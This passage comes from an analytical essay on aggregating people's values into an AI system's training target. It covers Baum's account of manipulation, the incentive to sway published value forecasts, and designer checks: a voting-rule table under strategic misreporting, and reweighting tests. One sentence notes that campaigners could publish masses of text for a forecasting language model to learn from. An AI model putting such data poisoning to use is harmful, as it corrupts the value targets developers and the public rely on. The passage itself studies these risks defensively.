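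People can also change what others value, whether through propaganda and forced assimilation or through teaching and honest argument. Baum's definition of manipulation includes all of these, and he accepts that some manipulation is good. We can't use society's combined values to decide which kinds are good, because the manipulation may already have changed them. For example, if only living adults count, killing opponents doesn't break any rule about standing or aggregation. We need the law or a separate moral theory to explain why it is wrong.

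One of Baum's suggestions is a hybrid system that mainly promotes wellbeing and follows society's values where this reduces wellbeing only slightly. This would limit what manipulators could achieve, but it would give more power to whoever defines wellbeing, and Baum acknowledges that designers can manipulate any ethical framework. He also thinks developers can wait and monitor the problem, because few AI systems are designed to follow society's combined values. That seems too relaxed, because ordinary training on pooled comparisons already combines people's values, even if nobody designed it to.

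### Published forecasts as a target for manipulation

If a developer announces that a system will follow a forecast of people's values, anyone who cares what the system does has a reason to influence the forecast. They could campaign to change the survey results it uses, or argue for a starting year that favors their views. If a language model makes the forecast, they could publish large amounts of text for it to learn from.

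Extrapolation can magnify a small distortion. Suppose 52 per cent of people belonged to Group 1 ten years ago and 55 per cent do now. A straight-line projection gives 58 per cent in ten years' time, and the mean rule then selects the referral. If a campaign raises the current survey figure by two points, to 57, the forecast rises by four, to 62, and the system gives the full plan. If the target were based directly on the current survey, the system would decline at either 55 or 57 per cent.

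Publishing a forecast might also change the values themselves. People may join what looks like the winning side, or a group that expects to lose may organise. These are guesses based on people's incentives, and the effects could partly cancel out. The incentive to manipulate a forecast is much weaker if forecasts only inform public debate, as Ghenis recommends, because changing the forecast then doesn't directly change the system.

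### Checks a designer can run

Before training anything, a developer can test how easily misreporting changes a target, as the table does for the four-option example. Under the mean rule, a group that misreports gives its favourite a 10 and everything else a 0. Under the other two rules, it ranks its favourite first, the evasive answer second, the referral third and the other group's favourite last.

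| Change | Majority rule | Mean rule | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Pool: Group 1 is 65% of the people counted | A | A | C |
| Pool: Group 1 is 46% of the people counted | B | B | B |
| Candidates: remove the evasive answer | A | B | A |
| Scale: each person's worst is 0 and best is 1 | A | A | C |
| Reports: Group 1 misreports | A | A | A |
| Reports: Group 2 misreports | A | B | B |
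| Reports: both groups misreport | A | A | D |

Majority rule changes least, but stability alone is not a reason to choose it, because a rule that always gave the full plan would never change. The table is more useful for finding decisions that need a public defence. For example, a developer using the Borda count should be able to explain why the evasive answer belongs on the list.

With real data, the developer can leave out one source of annotators at a time and reweight the groups. The developer can also refit the reward function after removing weak answers or adding near-duplicates, since these changes can affect the scores too. It is also useful to find the smallest number of people who could get a result they prefer by misreporting. In the four-option example, this number is 3 under the mean rule and 6 under the Borda count, while neither group could gain by misreporting under majority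 rule.

These checks apply to the target, and the trained system may behave differently. Bachmann and colleagues propose running a system with and without one group's stated preferences and counting how often the group likes the result less when its preferences are included. The count depends heavily on the test questions, so developers would need good benchmarks. Developers could also compare the system's answers with those it gives without public input. If everyone prefers the answers given without public input, the system is using that input badly.
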